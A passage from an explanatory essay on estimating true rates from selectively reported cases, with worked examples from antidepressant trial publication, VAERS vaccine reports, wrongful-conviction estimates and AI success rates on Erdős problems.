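The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a case no more likely to be on the other. Compilers who read each other's work break this assumption. If the second compiler had replaced ten cases that the first list lacked with ten more cases copied from that list, the overlap would be 30 and the estimated total only 80. The two lists would then name 70 different cases, so the estimate would leave only ten missing from both, when the real number was 50.

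The estimated total can be too low even when neither compiler copies the other. Suppose each list has an 80 percent chance of including any one of 50 prominent cases and a 10 percent chance of including any one of 200 obscure ones. Each list will have about 60 cases and about 34 will be on both, so the formula gives 106 when the true total is 250. The overlap consists almost entirely of prominent cases, and the compilers were much less likely to find the others. The estimate also leaves out any cases that neither compiler could have found. If the compilers divide the search between them, the overlap will be small and the estimate will be too high.

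Calculating a rate from an accurate total also requires the size of the pool. A T of 120 is 12 percent of a pool of 1,000 but 0.012 percent of a pool of a million.

### Antidepressant trials

In medicine, the curated sample may be the whole published literature. This is usually called *publication bias*. *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference* defines it as occurring when a study's chance of reaching the literature depends on its results. Companies, researchers and editors can each hold back some disappointing results, so the sample can be skewed without any single advocate selecting it.

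For antidepressants, the whole pool of trials is available. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to give the Food and Drug Administration the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. The agency sees the plans before the trials start, so a company can't easily hide a trial or change its goal afterwards. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) compares these records with the journals, covering 12 drugs and 12,564 patients. *Contour enhanced funnel plots for meta-analysis* (Palmer, Peters and colleagues, 2009) reproduces the counts.

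| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every journal article would have found that 48 of 51 trials, or 94 percent, favoured the drug. The FDA's figure was 38 of 74, or 51 percent.

Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials and 14 of the other 36, so the selection ratio λ is about 2.5. Dividing the published odds of 48 to 3 by 2.5 gives a base rate of 86 percent, which is still far too high. The formula corrects for missing trials but not for misreported ones, and the articles on 11 of the published trials presented questionable or negative results as positive. When those 11 are counted as not positive, the published odds are 37 to 14, and the correction gives 51 percent.

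*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* adds 31 trials of newer drugs to the 74 and reclassifies a few of the old ones. It finds that 98 percent of positive trials and 48 percent of the others were published, so λ is about 2. Ten of those others were published as positive because their authors left out unfavourable outcomes or replaced the main outcome with a secondary one. Another five had abstracts that claimed the drug worked although the main result was negative. Readers could have caught those five from the articles, but catching the ten required the FDA's reviews.

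In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of their 30 trials positive, and journals published all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, seven appeared with their true results, six never appeared, and two appeared only in a joint article that handled dropouts differently and reported a positive result. The share of unfavourable trials published with their true results was 47 percent, up from 11 percent for the older drugs.

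A correction that works for older trials can fail for newer ones. Turning the older literature's 48 to 3 into the FDA's 38 to 36 requires dividing the odds by about 15. For the newer drugs, journals showed 17 apparently positive trials and 7 others. Dividing those odds by 15 gives a base rate of 14 percent, but the FDA's figure was 50 percent. The correct divisor had fallen to about 2.4.

Turner and colleagues say the likely reasons for the improvement include trial registration, which journals began to require in 2005, and a 2007 law on reporting results, but add that lawsuits and bad publicity might have been enough. The improvement was also uneven, since two of the four drugs accounted for all the hidden or altered trials, and one of them, vilazodone, accounted for five of the six unpublished ones.

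The bias in the average benefit was smaller than the bias in the share of positive trials. Researchers measure the benefit as an effect size, the drug's advantage over placebo in standard deviations. For the older drugs it was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, and for the newer ones it was 0.29 and 0.24. When Turner and colleagues kept only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the effect size for the newer drugs was 0.33 in both sources. They point out that the FDA approves the doses that did well, so this comparison leaves out many of the results a company would have wanted to hide.

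### Estimating selection from the published results

Most fields have no register like the FDA's, but *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) shows that the selection ratio can sometimes be recovered from published results. In its model, a result x has a probability p(x) of being published. The distribution of published results is then the distribution of all results, with each value x weighted by p(x).

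One of their methods uses replications, in which other researchers repeat a published study on a new sample. Suppose journals published everything. Pairs with an original result of 3 and a replication result of 1 would then be just as common as pairs with 1 first and 3 second, because the original and the replication are two draws from the same distribution. If the pairs with 3 first are ten times as common, journals must be ten times as likely to publish a 3 as a 1. In symbols, if f(x, y) is how often an original result x goes with a replication result y, then

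p(3)/p(1) = f(3, 1)/f(1, 3)

This requires somebody to replicate the studies systematically and report every outcome. It fails if replications reach print mainly when they debunk the original.

Their other method needs only the original studies and their standard errors. Without selection, the results of imprecise studies should look like a more spread-out version of the results of precise ones. If imprecise studies with unimpressive results are scarcer than this pattern predicts, journals have probably been leaving them out. This assumes that precision is unrelated to the true effect, which would be wrong if, say, researchers ran larger studies when they expected smaller effects.

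Andrews and Kasy use large replication projects in psychology and experimental economics to estimate that statistically significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. If every effect that these fields tested were zero, 5 percent of studies would still be significant by chance, and a λ of 30 would make them 61 percent of the literature. In research on minimum wages, studies that found a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. In research on mass deworming and children's weight, insignificant results seemed more likely to be published, though the data were too noisy to rule out no selection at all. Because estimates range from about 1 to over 30, there is no sensible default for a field where nobody has estimated λ.

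The proof that an unrestricted λ fits every base rate applies to lists where each case is simply positive or not. λ can be estimated from published studies because they also have a numerical result and a standard error, and sometimes a replication, which restrict the possible combinations of effects and selection. A customer testimonial has none of these. Even for studies, Andrews and Kasy can identify only relative chances of publication, since halving the chance for every study would leave the literature looking the same. Their methods therefore can't be used to estimate how many unpublished studies there are.

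### How the corrections compared with the register

Researchers can test a correction by applying it to the antidepressant articles and comparing the result with the FDA's data. Moreno, Sutton and colleagues (2009) did this with a regression in *Novel methods to deal with publication biases*. They fitted a line relating each published trial's effect to its precision, then used it to predict the effect in a trial with no sampling error. For all the drugs together, their estimate was close to the FDA's. It was closer than the estimate from trim and fill, an older method that adds imaginary trials, mirroring published ones, where trials seem to be missing.

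In a discussion that Palmer and colleagues reproduce, Moreno and colleagues warn that the test used only one data set, in which industry paid for every trial, and that it treats the FDA's data as unbiased. They also doubt that the methods would suit side effects, where a company may prefer to hide the significant results.

In *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud (2012) set a harder test, which was to recover the right answer for each drug. They tried a regression similar to the earlier one, and a selection model that gives more weight to the kinds of trials that are seldom published. The first row of the table is a simple average of their estimates for the 12 drugs.

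| Effect size | FDA data | Journals | Selection model | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 drugs | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Paroxetine | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Sertraline | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Fluoxetine | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The selection model removed about 70 percent of the average error, and its estimates were closer to the FDA's than the journals' were for 11 of the 12 drugs. The exception was fluoxetine (Prozac). Every fluoxetine trial had been published, so there was little to correct, but the model lowered the estimate anyway because it assumes that selection works in much the same way for all the drugs. For sertraline (Zoloft), where 60 percent of the trials were unpublished, the same assumption made the correction too small.

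The regression overcorrected, cutting the average to half the FDA's figure, with very wide margins of error. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Supplement to the paper Identification of and correction for publication bias*, explain that any such regression may miss the true average when journals select on significance, because it fits a straight line to a curved relation between results and precision.

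The selection model also relied on rough guesses about how likely publication was, which Trinquart and colleagues had to supply. Their central guesses were 80 percent for the most precise trials and 40 percent for the least precise. Those are reasonable values for a literature in which 51 of 74 trials were published, but we know that figure only from the register. Someone correcting a literature without a register could easily make worse guesses.

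### Vaccine side effects

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) is a US government database that accepts reports from doctors, manufacturers and the public about health problems after a vaccination. People who quote its totals often want to know the inclusion probability a, which is the share of real events that the totals include.

*The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020) measured this sensitivity for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a serious condition in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Miller, McNeil and colleagues divided VAERS reports per million doses by the rate in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links the vaccination and medical records of about 9 million members of American healthcare organisations. The table gives some of their results and three older ones they cite.

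| Event and vaccine | Share reported | Multiply reports by |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis, 2009 H1N1 pandemic flu | 76% | 1.3 |
| Paralytic polio, oral polio vaccine | 68% | 1.5 |
| Intussusception (a bowel obstruction), rotavirus | 47% | 2.1 |
| Anaphylaxis, measles, mumps and rubella | 25% | 4 |
| Anaphylaxis, influenza of all types | 13% | 7.7 |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome, 2012–13 seasonal flu | 12% | 8.3 |
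| Rash, measles, mumps and rubella | Under 1% | Over 100 |

The 47 percent figure for intussusception comes from the overlap between VAERS and another source. If doctors who reported a case to one were also more likely to report it to the other, the true number of cases was higher than the estimate and the share reported to VAERS was below 47 percent.

The share of cases that get reported depends on severity. Someone who applied the share for rashes to anaphylaxis after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine would overstate the rate of anaphylaxis at least 25-fold. Publicity seems to affect the share too. Miller and colleagues suggest that the high share for anaphylaxis after the 2009 pandemic vaccine may reflect a campaign to encourage reporting. For the other six vaccines they studied, the share was between 13 and 27 percent.

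That narrower range is useful. If a new vaccine had ten genuine reports of anaphylaxis in 10 million doses, the true rate would be between about 4 and 8 per million. But a closely watched new vaccine may be more like the pandemic one, and then the rate could be as low as 1.3 per million. In any case, the rate would be at least 1 per million.

The share of cases that gets reported can depend as much on who receives a vaccine as on which vaccine it is. After the 2009 pandemic vaccine, VAERS received 3.35 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome per million men aged 17 to 44 in the US military, and 0.93 per million civilian men of the same ages. The true rates were probably similar, but the military has its own policy on reporting to VAERS. Miller and colleagues calculate that VAERS received reports of 55 percent of cases among the servicemen and 15 percent among the civilians. The two groups had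 only five and eight reports, so chance may explain part of the gap.

Some of the measured shares are very uncertain. The highest share for Guillain-Barré syndrome, 64 percent after a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), depends on a single case among 2.8 million doses in the comparison data. A single case is compatible with a true rate of up to 2 per million, and at that rate VAERS would have captured only about 11 percent of cases. The VAERS count also included cases that began up to 200 days after vaccination, while the comparison data included only those that began within 42 days.

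The choice of case definition can double the estimated share of cases that were reported. For anaphylaxis after a pneumonia vaccine, the share was 13 percent when analysts counted only cases that met a formal definition or had a doctor's diagnosis, and 27 percent when they counted every report with a matching code, though the two analyses covered slightly different years. Several of the reporting rates also count doses that manufacturers distributed but nobody received, which makes the share look lower than it was.

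The correction is also most reliable when the true rate is already known, which is when it is least needed. Miller and colleagues needed the true rate from the Datalink to measure a for a given vaccine, so dividing the VAERS figure by a only gives the Datalink figure back. The formula adds something only when an analyst applies that value of a to a vaccine or event that nobody has measured, and the table shows how much a can differ between vaccines or events.

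Some analyses of VAERS don't use the number of doses. *Association of Guillain–Barré Syndrome With Nonavalent Human Papillomavirus Vaccine* (González Mariño, 2026) found 11 reports of the syndrome among 14,367 reports about a newer HPV vaccine. That ratio, about 1 in 1,300, is the syndrome's share of reports, not its risk per dose. It also differs from the syndrome's share of all health problems after the vaccine, because people report serious illnesses far more readily than rashes and sore arms.

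González Mariño instead compares the syndrome's share of reports for this vaccine with its share for all other vaccines, and looks for a ratio of at least 2. By the odds formula, this works if λ is the same for this vaccine as for the others, because it then cancels. λ would differ if, for example, news stories linking HPV vaccines to the syndrome had prompted neurologists to report cases that they would not have reported after a flu shot.

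## How often are innocent people convicted?

By April 2025, the National Registry of Exonerations had more than 3,600 American cases dating back to 1989, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Black Americans Nearly Eight Times More Likely To Be Wrongfully Convicted* (2025). The Registry's counts by cause, which appear in *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* (2026), imply a total of about 3,800. An exoneration is an official decision that clears a convicted person because of new evidence of innocence. Because the Registry lists only cleared cases, researchers need other sources for the number of convictions and the chance that a wrongful one is detected, and their methods vary widely. Thomas's *Where Have All the Innocents Gone?* (2018) reports published estimates from 0.027 to 15 percent, with most between 0.5 and 2 percent.

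Zalman and Norris (2021) explain in *Measuring Innocence* that a case enters the Registry only if somebody reinvestigates it, finds good evidence of innocence and wins, often after years of litigation. Ordinary appeals seldom help because they generally deal with procedural errors, according to *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* (2026). MSUToday's *MSU professor's report reveals nearly 150 exonerations in 2024* (2025) reports that the 147 people exonerated that year had spent an average of 13.5 years in prison. The number of known exonerations also varies by source. When the Registry had 2,768, a list that vets its cases less carefully had 5,253.

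### Scalia's 0.027 percent

The lowest of these estimates began with a much shorter list, the one in *Exonerations in the United States 1989 Through 2003* (Gross, Jacoby and colleagues, 2005). Gross and his students drew mostly on the websites of three organisations that track or work on wrongful convictions, and found 340 exonerations, 144 of them based on DNA evidence.

Joshua Marquis, a district attorney in Oregon, responded in *The New York Times*. To give Gross the benefit of the doubt, he raised the 340 to 4,000, then divided by the 15 million felony convictions of the same 15 years to get an error rate of 0.027 percent. Five months later Justice Antonin Scalia quoted the figure in *Kansas v. Marsh*, a Supreme Court death penalty case, and concluded that the risk of a mistaken death sentence had fallen to "an insignificant minimum".

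Marquis was in effect assuming that 8.5 percent of wrongful convictions (340 out of 4,000) end in exoneration. He had no evidence for that number. Gross (2006) points out in *Souter Passant, Scalia Rampant* that 96 percent of the known exonerations were for rape or murder, which make up less than one in 50 felony convictions. If 8.5 percent were right for every kind of crime, about 1.3 percent of rape and murder convictions would be wrongful, compared with about one in 92,000 other felony convictions. The rate of wrongful convictions in American courts would then be more than a thousand times as high for rape and murder as for other felonies, such as burglary and drug crimes.

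Gross's simpler explanation is that hardly anyone finds the other errors. DNA evidence is almost entirely limited to rape cases. The average exoneration takes ten years, and most people convicted of burglary, assault or drug offences are free long before that, so they have little reason to keep contesting their convictions. He concludes that Scalia's ratio, if it means anything, applies only to rape and murder and needs multiplying by about 50 "for starts".

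The lawyer David Feige adjusted the denominator differently in a *Boston Globe* article that Nyhan (2008) quotes. He excluded guilty pleas, which account for about 95 percent of felony convictions. Removing those 14.25 million pleas reduces the denominator to 750,000 and raises the rate from about 3 in 10,000 to about 50 in 10,000. Excluding pleas is reasonable for estimating how often contested trials go wrong, but Feige left any innocent people who had pleaded guilty in the numerator. Innocent people do plead guilty, sometimes to avoid the risk of a much longer sentence. By October 2016, 17 percent of the Registry's exonerees had done so.

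The 4,000 was a guess, so the 0.027 percent is neither a bound nor a proper correction. Even the uncorrected 340 out of 15 million isn't strictly a lower bound. More than half of the 340 had served at least ten years, so many of them were convicted before 1989 and don't belong to the pool that Marquis divided by. The guess also looks less plausible now that the Registry's total is close to 4,000. That total covers more years than Marquis did, but nobody supposes that it is complete.

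### Following every death sentence

In *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) studied death sentences because their number is known and people search hard for mistakes in them. Death sentences make up less than 0.1 percent of American prison sentences but about 12 percent of known exonerations. Nearly all death sentences follow a jury trial, courts review every one, and the prisoner usually has a lawyer for as long as the sentence stands. Judges and governors are also more willing to listen to a claim of innocence when the alternative is an execution.

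The federal government tracks everyone sentenced to death, a total of 7,482 people between January 1973 and December 2004. At the end of 2004, their cases stood as follows.

| Status | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still on death row | 3,449 | 46.1% |
| Moved off death row but not exonerated | 2,675 | 35.8% |
| Executed | 943 | 12.6% |
| Died on death row of other causes | 298 | 4.0% |
| Exonerated | 117 | 1.6% |

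If the 117 really were innocent, at least 1.6 percent of the people in this pool were innocent. The true rate is probably much higher, partly because exonerations from death row took ten years on average, and many of the people still there had arrived only a year or two earlier.

The other reason is that most people sentenced to death eventually have the sentence reduced to life in prison, and then the search for errors largely stops. Only 10 of the 117 exonerations came from proceedings that began after the threat of execution had ended. Gross and colleagues found that prisoners who had left death row were exonerated at about one-eighth the rate of those who stayed, after adjusting for the time each person spent on and off death row. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 6 to 27 percent of the death-row rate.

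They therefore asked how many would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed under threat of execution. Medical researchers use survival analysis for similar questions when patients drop out of a trial early. Suppose 1,000 people are sentenced to death in the same year. Ten years later, 10 are exonerated and another 490 leave death row for other reasons. After ten more years, 10 of the remaining 500 are exonerated. Dividing all 20 exonerations by 1,000 gives 2 percent, but this assumes that people kept investigating the cases of the 490 who left. Survival analysis instead divides the exonerations at each point by the number of people still on death row at that point. The chance of exoneration was 1 percent at the first point and 2 percent at the second, so someone who stayed throughout had a chance of 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3 percent.

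Gross and colleagues applied this method to the 107 exonerations that began while the defendant was under threat of execution. They estimate that 4.1 percent of people who stayed under that threat for 21.4 years would be exonerated, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.8 to 5.2 percent.

They call 4.1 percent a conservative estimate of wrongful convictions because it counts as guilty everyone who would not have been exonerated within 21.4 years. Some innocent people certainly take longer to be exonerated. The Death Penalty Information Center, which keeps the list of death-row exonerations they used, reports that those exonerated in 2024 had waited an average of 38.7 years.

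The method also assumes that people who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed. Gross and colleagues doubt this. People who were executed were probably less likely to be innocent, because lawyers and courts examine cases most closely as an execution approaches. Those moved to ordinary prisons were probably more likely to be innocent, because judges and governors sometimes reduce a sentence when they doubt the person's guilt. About three times as many people were moved as were executed, so the second effect could easily be larger.

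Gross and colleagues tested how much this matters. They started from 2.2 percent, the chance of exoneration within 21.4 years if nobody who was executed or resentenced could ever have been exonerated. They then kept the chance at zero for people who were executed and varied it for people who were resentenced. The table shows their results, along with the result of giving resentenced people the average chance.

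| Chance of exoneration for resentenced people, had they stayed | Estimated rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Average (2.2%) | 3.3% |
| 1.77 times the average | 4.1% |
| Twice the average | 4.4% |

Gross and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that resentenced prisoners are twice as likely as average to be innocent, though their evidence is only anecdotal. The 4.1 percent figure is therefore a corrected estimate that may also be a lower bound, but a less certain one than 1.6 percent. A reader who thinks resentenced prisoners are no more likely than average to be innocent should prefer a figure nearer 3 percent.

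Later exonerations can't settle what the true rate is. The Center's list had grown to 203 people by September 2026. Even if all of them had come from the original 7,482, only 2.7 percent of that group would have been exonerated. The true rate could still be 4.1 percent if most searches for evidence of innocence end when a prisoner is resentenced, but it could also be lower.

### Guilty people on the list

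Scalia's opinion attacked the lists as well as the rate. He named Jay Smith, a Pennsylvania school principal sentenced to death for killing a teacher and her two children. A court barred a retrial because of prosecutorial misconduct, but when Smith sued for false imprisonment, a federal appeals court said it was still convinced of his guilt. Scalia also named Jeremy Sheets of Nebraska. Prosecutors didn't retry Sheets after they could no longer use the taped confession of an accomplice who had killed himself in jail.

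Gross replied that he and his students had said a few of their 340 exonerees might be guilty. They had defined exoneration by the legal outcome because they didn't trust their own judgment of cases they knew only third-hand. Officials can also wrongly believe that an innocent person is guilty. *Exonerations in the United States 1989 Through 2003* describes some state officials who still doubted exonerees' innocence, sometimes despite extraordinary evidence, and gives the example of Charles Fain, whom DNA cleared in Idaho after 18 years on death row.

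Cassell makes the same complaint about the Death Penalty Information Center's list in *Overstating America's Wrongful Conviction Rate?* (2018). The list includes people whose convictions were overturned for lack of evidence, such as Robert Cox of Florida, even though the court that freed Cox agreed there was strong suspicion against him.

This criticism is fair, but it doesn't change the estimate much. Gross and colleagues calculate that the estimate would fall from 4.1 percent to 3.7 percent if 10 percent of the exonerated were guilty, and to 3.3 percent if 20 percent were. More than 99 percent would have to be guilty to bring it down to Scalia's figure. DNA testing after conviction accounted for 18 of the 142 death-row exonerations that Gross and colleagues knew of. If those 18 were the only innocent people sentenced to death since 1973, the rate would still be about 0.2 percent.

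Scalia also argued that an exoneration is a success of the legal system, because somebody caught the mistake in time. This is a reasonable point about a different base rate, the share of executed people who were innocent, which Gross and colleagues don't estimate. Applying 4.1 percent to the 1,320 people executed since 1977 would give more than 50 innocent people. They think that figure is too high, though they call it "all but certain" that several of those executed were innocent.

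Scalia's evidence that no innocent person had been executed is weak. He wrote that nobody could point to a single clear case, but Gross notes that there is no generally available procedure for exonerating people after they are executed. Innocent people who were executed therefore have almost no chance of appearing on an official list, and weighting the listed cases can't correct for their absence. Gross describes four executed men who he thinks were probably innocent, including Carlos DeLuna. Prosecutors had called the man DeLuna blamed a "phantom", but the *Chicago Tribune* found that the man was real and had told friends and relatives that he committed the crime.

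### From death row to other violent crimes

Gross and colleagues say their result can't be generalised to other crimes. They suspect the error rate is higher for murder, because police and prosecutors are more likely to pursue a case on weak evidence when somebody has died, but they know of no data that would confirm this.

Exoneration rates don't help decide this. Cassell cites a later calculation by Gross for 1996 to 2004. Relative to the number of convictions, exonerations were 8.5 times as common for rape as for robbery, 37 times as common for murder without a death sentence, and 210 times as common for death sentences. These ratios depend on both how often courts make mistakes and how often those mistakes are discovered. Cassell agrees that much of the gap probably comes from differences in detection.

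He nevertheless tries to estimate a rate for all violent crime. He starts with Risinger's *Innocents Convicted* (2007), which studied death sentences for rape and murder from 1982 to 1989. Risinger divided the number of people cleared by DNA by the estimated number of cases in which usable DNA would have survived, and got 3.3 percent. This figure corrects for missing DNA but omits errors that DNA can't reveal, so Risinger treated it as a minimum and suggested 5 percent as a generous maximum. DNA had cleared only 11 people, so chance alone leaves a range of about 1.6 to 5.9 percent around the 3.3 percent figure.

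Cassell gets from there to all violent crimes in three steps.

1. He takes Risinger's 5 percent and subtracts the 3.3 percent, because DNA tests would now prevent those convictions. He rounds the remaining 1.7 percent up to 2 percent.
2. He assumes that the wrong person could be convicted in only about a quarter of violent crimes, so the error rate at trial is 0.5 percent.
3. He assumes that 95 percent of all convictions come from guilty pleas, but only 20 percent of wrongful convictions do.

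Out of 100,000 convictions, 5,000 would then come from trials, and 25 of those would be wrongful. If those 25 are 80 percent of all wrongful convictions, the total is about 31, or 0.031 percent. Cassell halves and doubles this estimate to get a range of 0.016 to 0.062 percent.

Cassell's subtraction makes sense for rape. According to Gross, about a quarter of the FBI's pretrial DNA tests don't match the suspect, and most of those suspects are cleared. But DNA is rarely available in robbery cases, so it can't have prevented many mistakes there. Cassell subtracts first and then applies the result to all violent crime, which removes errors that DNA testing would never have prevented.

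In the second step, Cassell makes the good observation that everyone may agree on who did it in a bar fight or a killing in self-defence, and he counts only people who were factually innocent. He notes that strangers commit only about 21 percent of homicides. But an innocent person can also be convicted because an acquaintance lied. Perjury or false accusation contributed to 65 percent of the exonerations in *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions*, compared with 27 percent for mistaken identification.

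Most of the difference between Cassell and his opponents comes from the third step. His 20 percent is the Registry's 17 percent, rounded up in case exonerations understate the problem. Using that figure means assuming that an innocent person who pleaded guilty is almost as likely to be exonerated as one who went to trial. Gross and colleagues question this assumption because few guilty pleas get any review. The table changes only the 20 percent and keeps Cassell's other numbers.

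| Share of wrongful convictions that came from guilty pleas | Overall rate |
|---|---|
| 20% (Cassell) | 0.031% |
| 50% | 0.05% |
| 80% | 0.13% |
| 95% | 0.5% |

The last row shows the overall rate if pleas were as error-prone as trials. That is probably too pessimistic, because Cassell cites evidence that innocent people are more reluctant than guilty ones to accept a deal. But nobody knows how much more reluctant they are, and the difference can change the overall rate by a factor of 16. Zalman and Norris criticise the published estimates in general for ignoring guilty pleas or making unsupported assumptions about them.

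Ronald Allen and Larry Laudan, who devised the method, had used other inputs and got 0.84 percent, 27 times Cassell's figure. Both results are corrections, not upper or lower limits. Cassell may be right that his range has "at least as firm a foundation" as many others, but that is a low standard.

### Testing people who had not claimed to be innocent

Every estimate so far depends on somebody having fought for an exoneration. A project in Virginia avoided this because Mary Jane Burton, who analysed blood and other body fluids for the state, attached swabs and cuttings from the evidence to her paper files and taught her trainees to do the same. Virginia destroyed almost all its other forensic evidence from the period, but these samples survived. Decades later the state could test them for DNA, whether or not the convicted person had ever claimed to be innocent.

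In *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Convictions*, Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues (2017) analysed 714 convictions for murder or sexual assault, nearly all from 1973 to 1987. They set aside the convictions for homicide alone, because only 20 of them gave a DNA result that could include or exclude the convicted person. Of the 430 convictions involving a sexual assault, 231 gave a usable result. In 29 of these, or 12.6 percent, the DNA excluded the convicted person and supported a claim of innocence. Cases with usable DNA tended to be more recent and to involve a conviction for rape, so Walsh and colleagues weighted them to match all 430, which lowered the estimate to 11.6 percent.

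A DNA exclusion doesn't always mean innocence. In one case, court records showed that the man had confessed to attempted rape, that his co-defendant had testified against him, and that a urologist had said he might have been impotent at the time. This could explain why none of his DNA was found, so Walsh and colleagues no longer counted the test as support for innocence. In another case, a man had pleaded guilty to statutory rape, but the records showed that he had first denied any contact with the victim and that she had been unsure when she picked him out, so they still counted that test as support for innocence.

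They checked 31 apparent exonerations against court records and moved 14 of them to the weaker category. They never found the records for seven others. If those seven were like the 31, about three of them should have moved too.

Walsh and colleagues say that 11.6 percent may be an upper bound because some of the remaining 29 people could be guilty. Correcting for that would lower the estimate, but the true rate could still be above 11.6 percent if wrongful convictions were more common among the 199 cases without a usable result than among similar cases with one. If all 29 people were wrongly convicted and nothing is assumed about those 199 cases, the rate could be anywhere from 6.7 to 53 percent. Chance alone gives the unweighted figure a wide confidence interval, from about 8 to 17 percent.

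There was also some selection in which cases reached the files. Walsh and colleagues call the sample nearly unbiased because the laboratory assigned cases to its analysts at random. Random assignment addresses the worry that Burton's cases were unlike her colleagues', but not Cassell's suspicion that the police sent evidence to the laboratory mainly when the attacker's identity was in dispute. Cassell also asks whether Burton kept a sample from every case or only from those where she expected to testify. Either kind of selection would make wrongful convictions more common in the files than among Virginia's rape convictions as a whole.

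Walsh and colleagues also added five people whose exonerations had prompted the project and whose samples the state had tested earlier. The researchers say that all five would otherwise have qualified for the study, and that they found no sign of other early tests with a different result. Cassell finds the addition hard to justify because the study was supposed to cover convictions with a file from Burton's laboratory, and the researchers had none for these five. If all five are among the 29, leaving them out gives 24 of 226, or 10.6 percent, so the dispute matters less than the uncertainty about the 199.

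Even a perfect estimate for these cases would be little help in estimating how often innocent people are convicted today, because the cases date from before DNA testing, which would now clear many of the same suspects before trial. Walsh and colleagues checked whether Virginia was typical by comparing the share of felony cases that its courts dismissed in 1985 with the share in other states. The share was 33 percent in Virginia and 16 percent on average. They report that the difference isn't statistically significant, but either way, a dismissal rate for all felonies is a poor guide to how often rape trials convict the wrong man.

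### Asking officials and prisoners

In the 1980s, Arye Rattner and C. Ronald Huff surveyed state attorneys general, and police, prosecutors, judges and defence lawyers in Ohio, about how often wrongful convictions happen. Zalman and Norris report that the answers ranged from never to between 6 and 10 percent, and that Rattner and Huff settled on 0.5 percent. That figure neither sets a bound on the true rate nor corrects for undetected errors, because the respondents saw the same few exonerations as everyone else and had no way to observe the mistakes that nobody caught.

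Another way to estimate the rate is to ask prisoners, who know whether they committed the crime. Penn Arts & Sciences' *Wrongful Convictions Reported for 6 Percent of Crimes* describes a survey of nearly 3,000 people entering Pennsylvania's state prisons, in which 6 percent reported being wrongfully convicted. The criminologist Charles Loeffler, one of the researchers, calls this an upper bound because he expects false answers to come mainly from guilty people who say they are innocent. Six percent is low enough to suggest that most guilty prisoners told the truth. But it is an upper bound only for people sent to state prison, and only if few innocent prisoners told the interviewers they were guilty, as some had already told a court by pleading guilty.

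## How often does AI solve the open mathematical problems it is given?

AI systems have solved open problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. The timeline in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) includes three examples. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial maps can be inverted. In November he and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Any one of these results shows that AI can solve open problems, but the success rate also depends on how many problems the same systems failed to solve.

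Early in 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that negative results rarely get published while positive ones go viral, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Tao also keeps a public wiki of AI contributions to Erdős problems. It can show how many problems AI has helped with, but not how often people have tried a chatbot on a problem without success.

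Erdős problems are a natural place to look for a denominator because Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website. Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, mostly in number theory and combinatorics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the site had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

### The first denominators

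In early 2026, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. The Decoder put the success rate in the database at 1 to 2 percent, with the successes clustered on easier problems.

Attempts aren't all comparable, though, because some people prompt the model better than others. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to present problems as easier than they were. Someone who prompted the same model less skilfully would have had a lower success rate on the same problems.

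In January a team led by Google DeepMind used its Gemini model to go through 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, Quanta Magazine reports. Those 13 conjectures are 1.9 percent of the 700, but that percentage isn't a success rate.

The nine problems with old solutions were never open. The site called a problem "open" if Bloom didn't know of a solution. Removing the nine from both the successes and the pool leaves 4 out of 691, or 0.6 percent. Some of the remaining 687 may also have existing solutions that nobody has noticed, so the rate among truly open problems could be slightly higher. The nine are successes at searching the literature, and the pool for that task is the unknown number of problems the site had mislabelled, which is at least 1.3 percent of the 700.

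Mathematicians and hobbyists have often thought that AI had solved an open problem when the problem had already been solved. On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto announced what he and Price believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Another Erdős problem, which GPT-5.2 Pro had apparently solved, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

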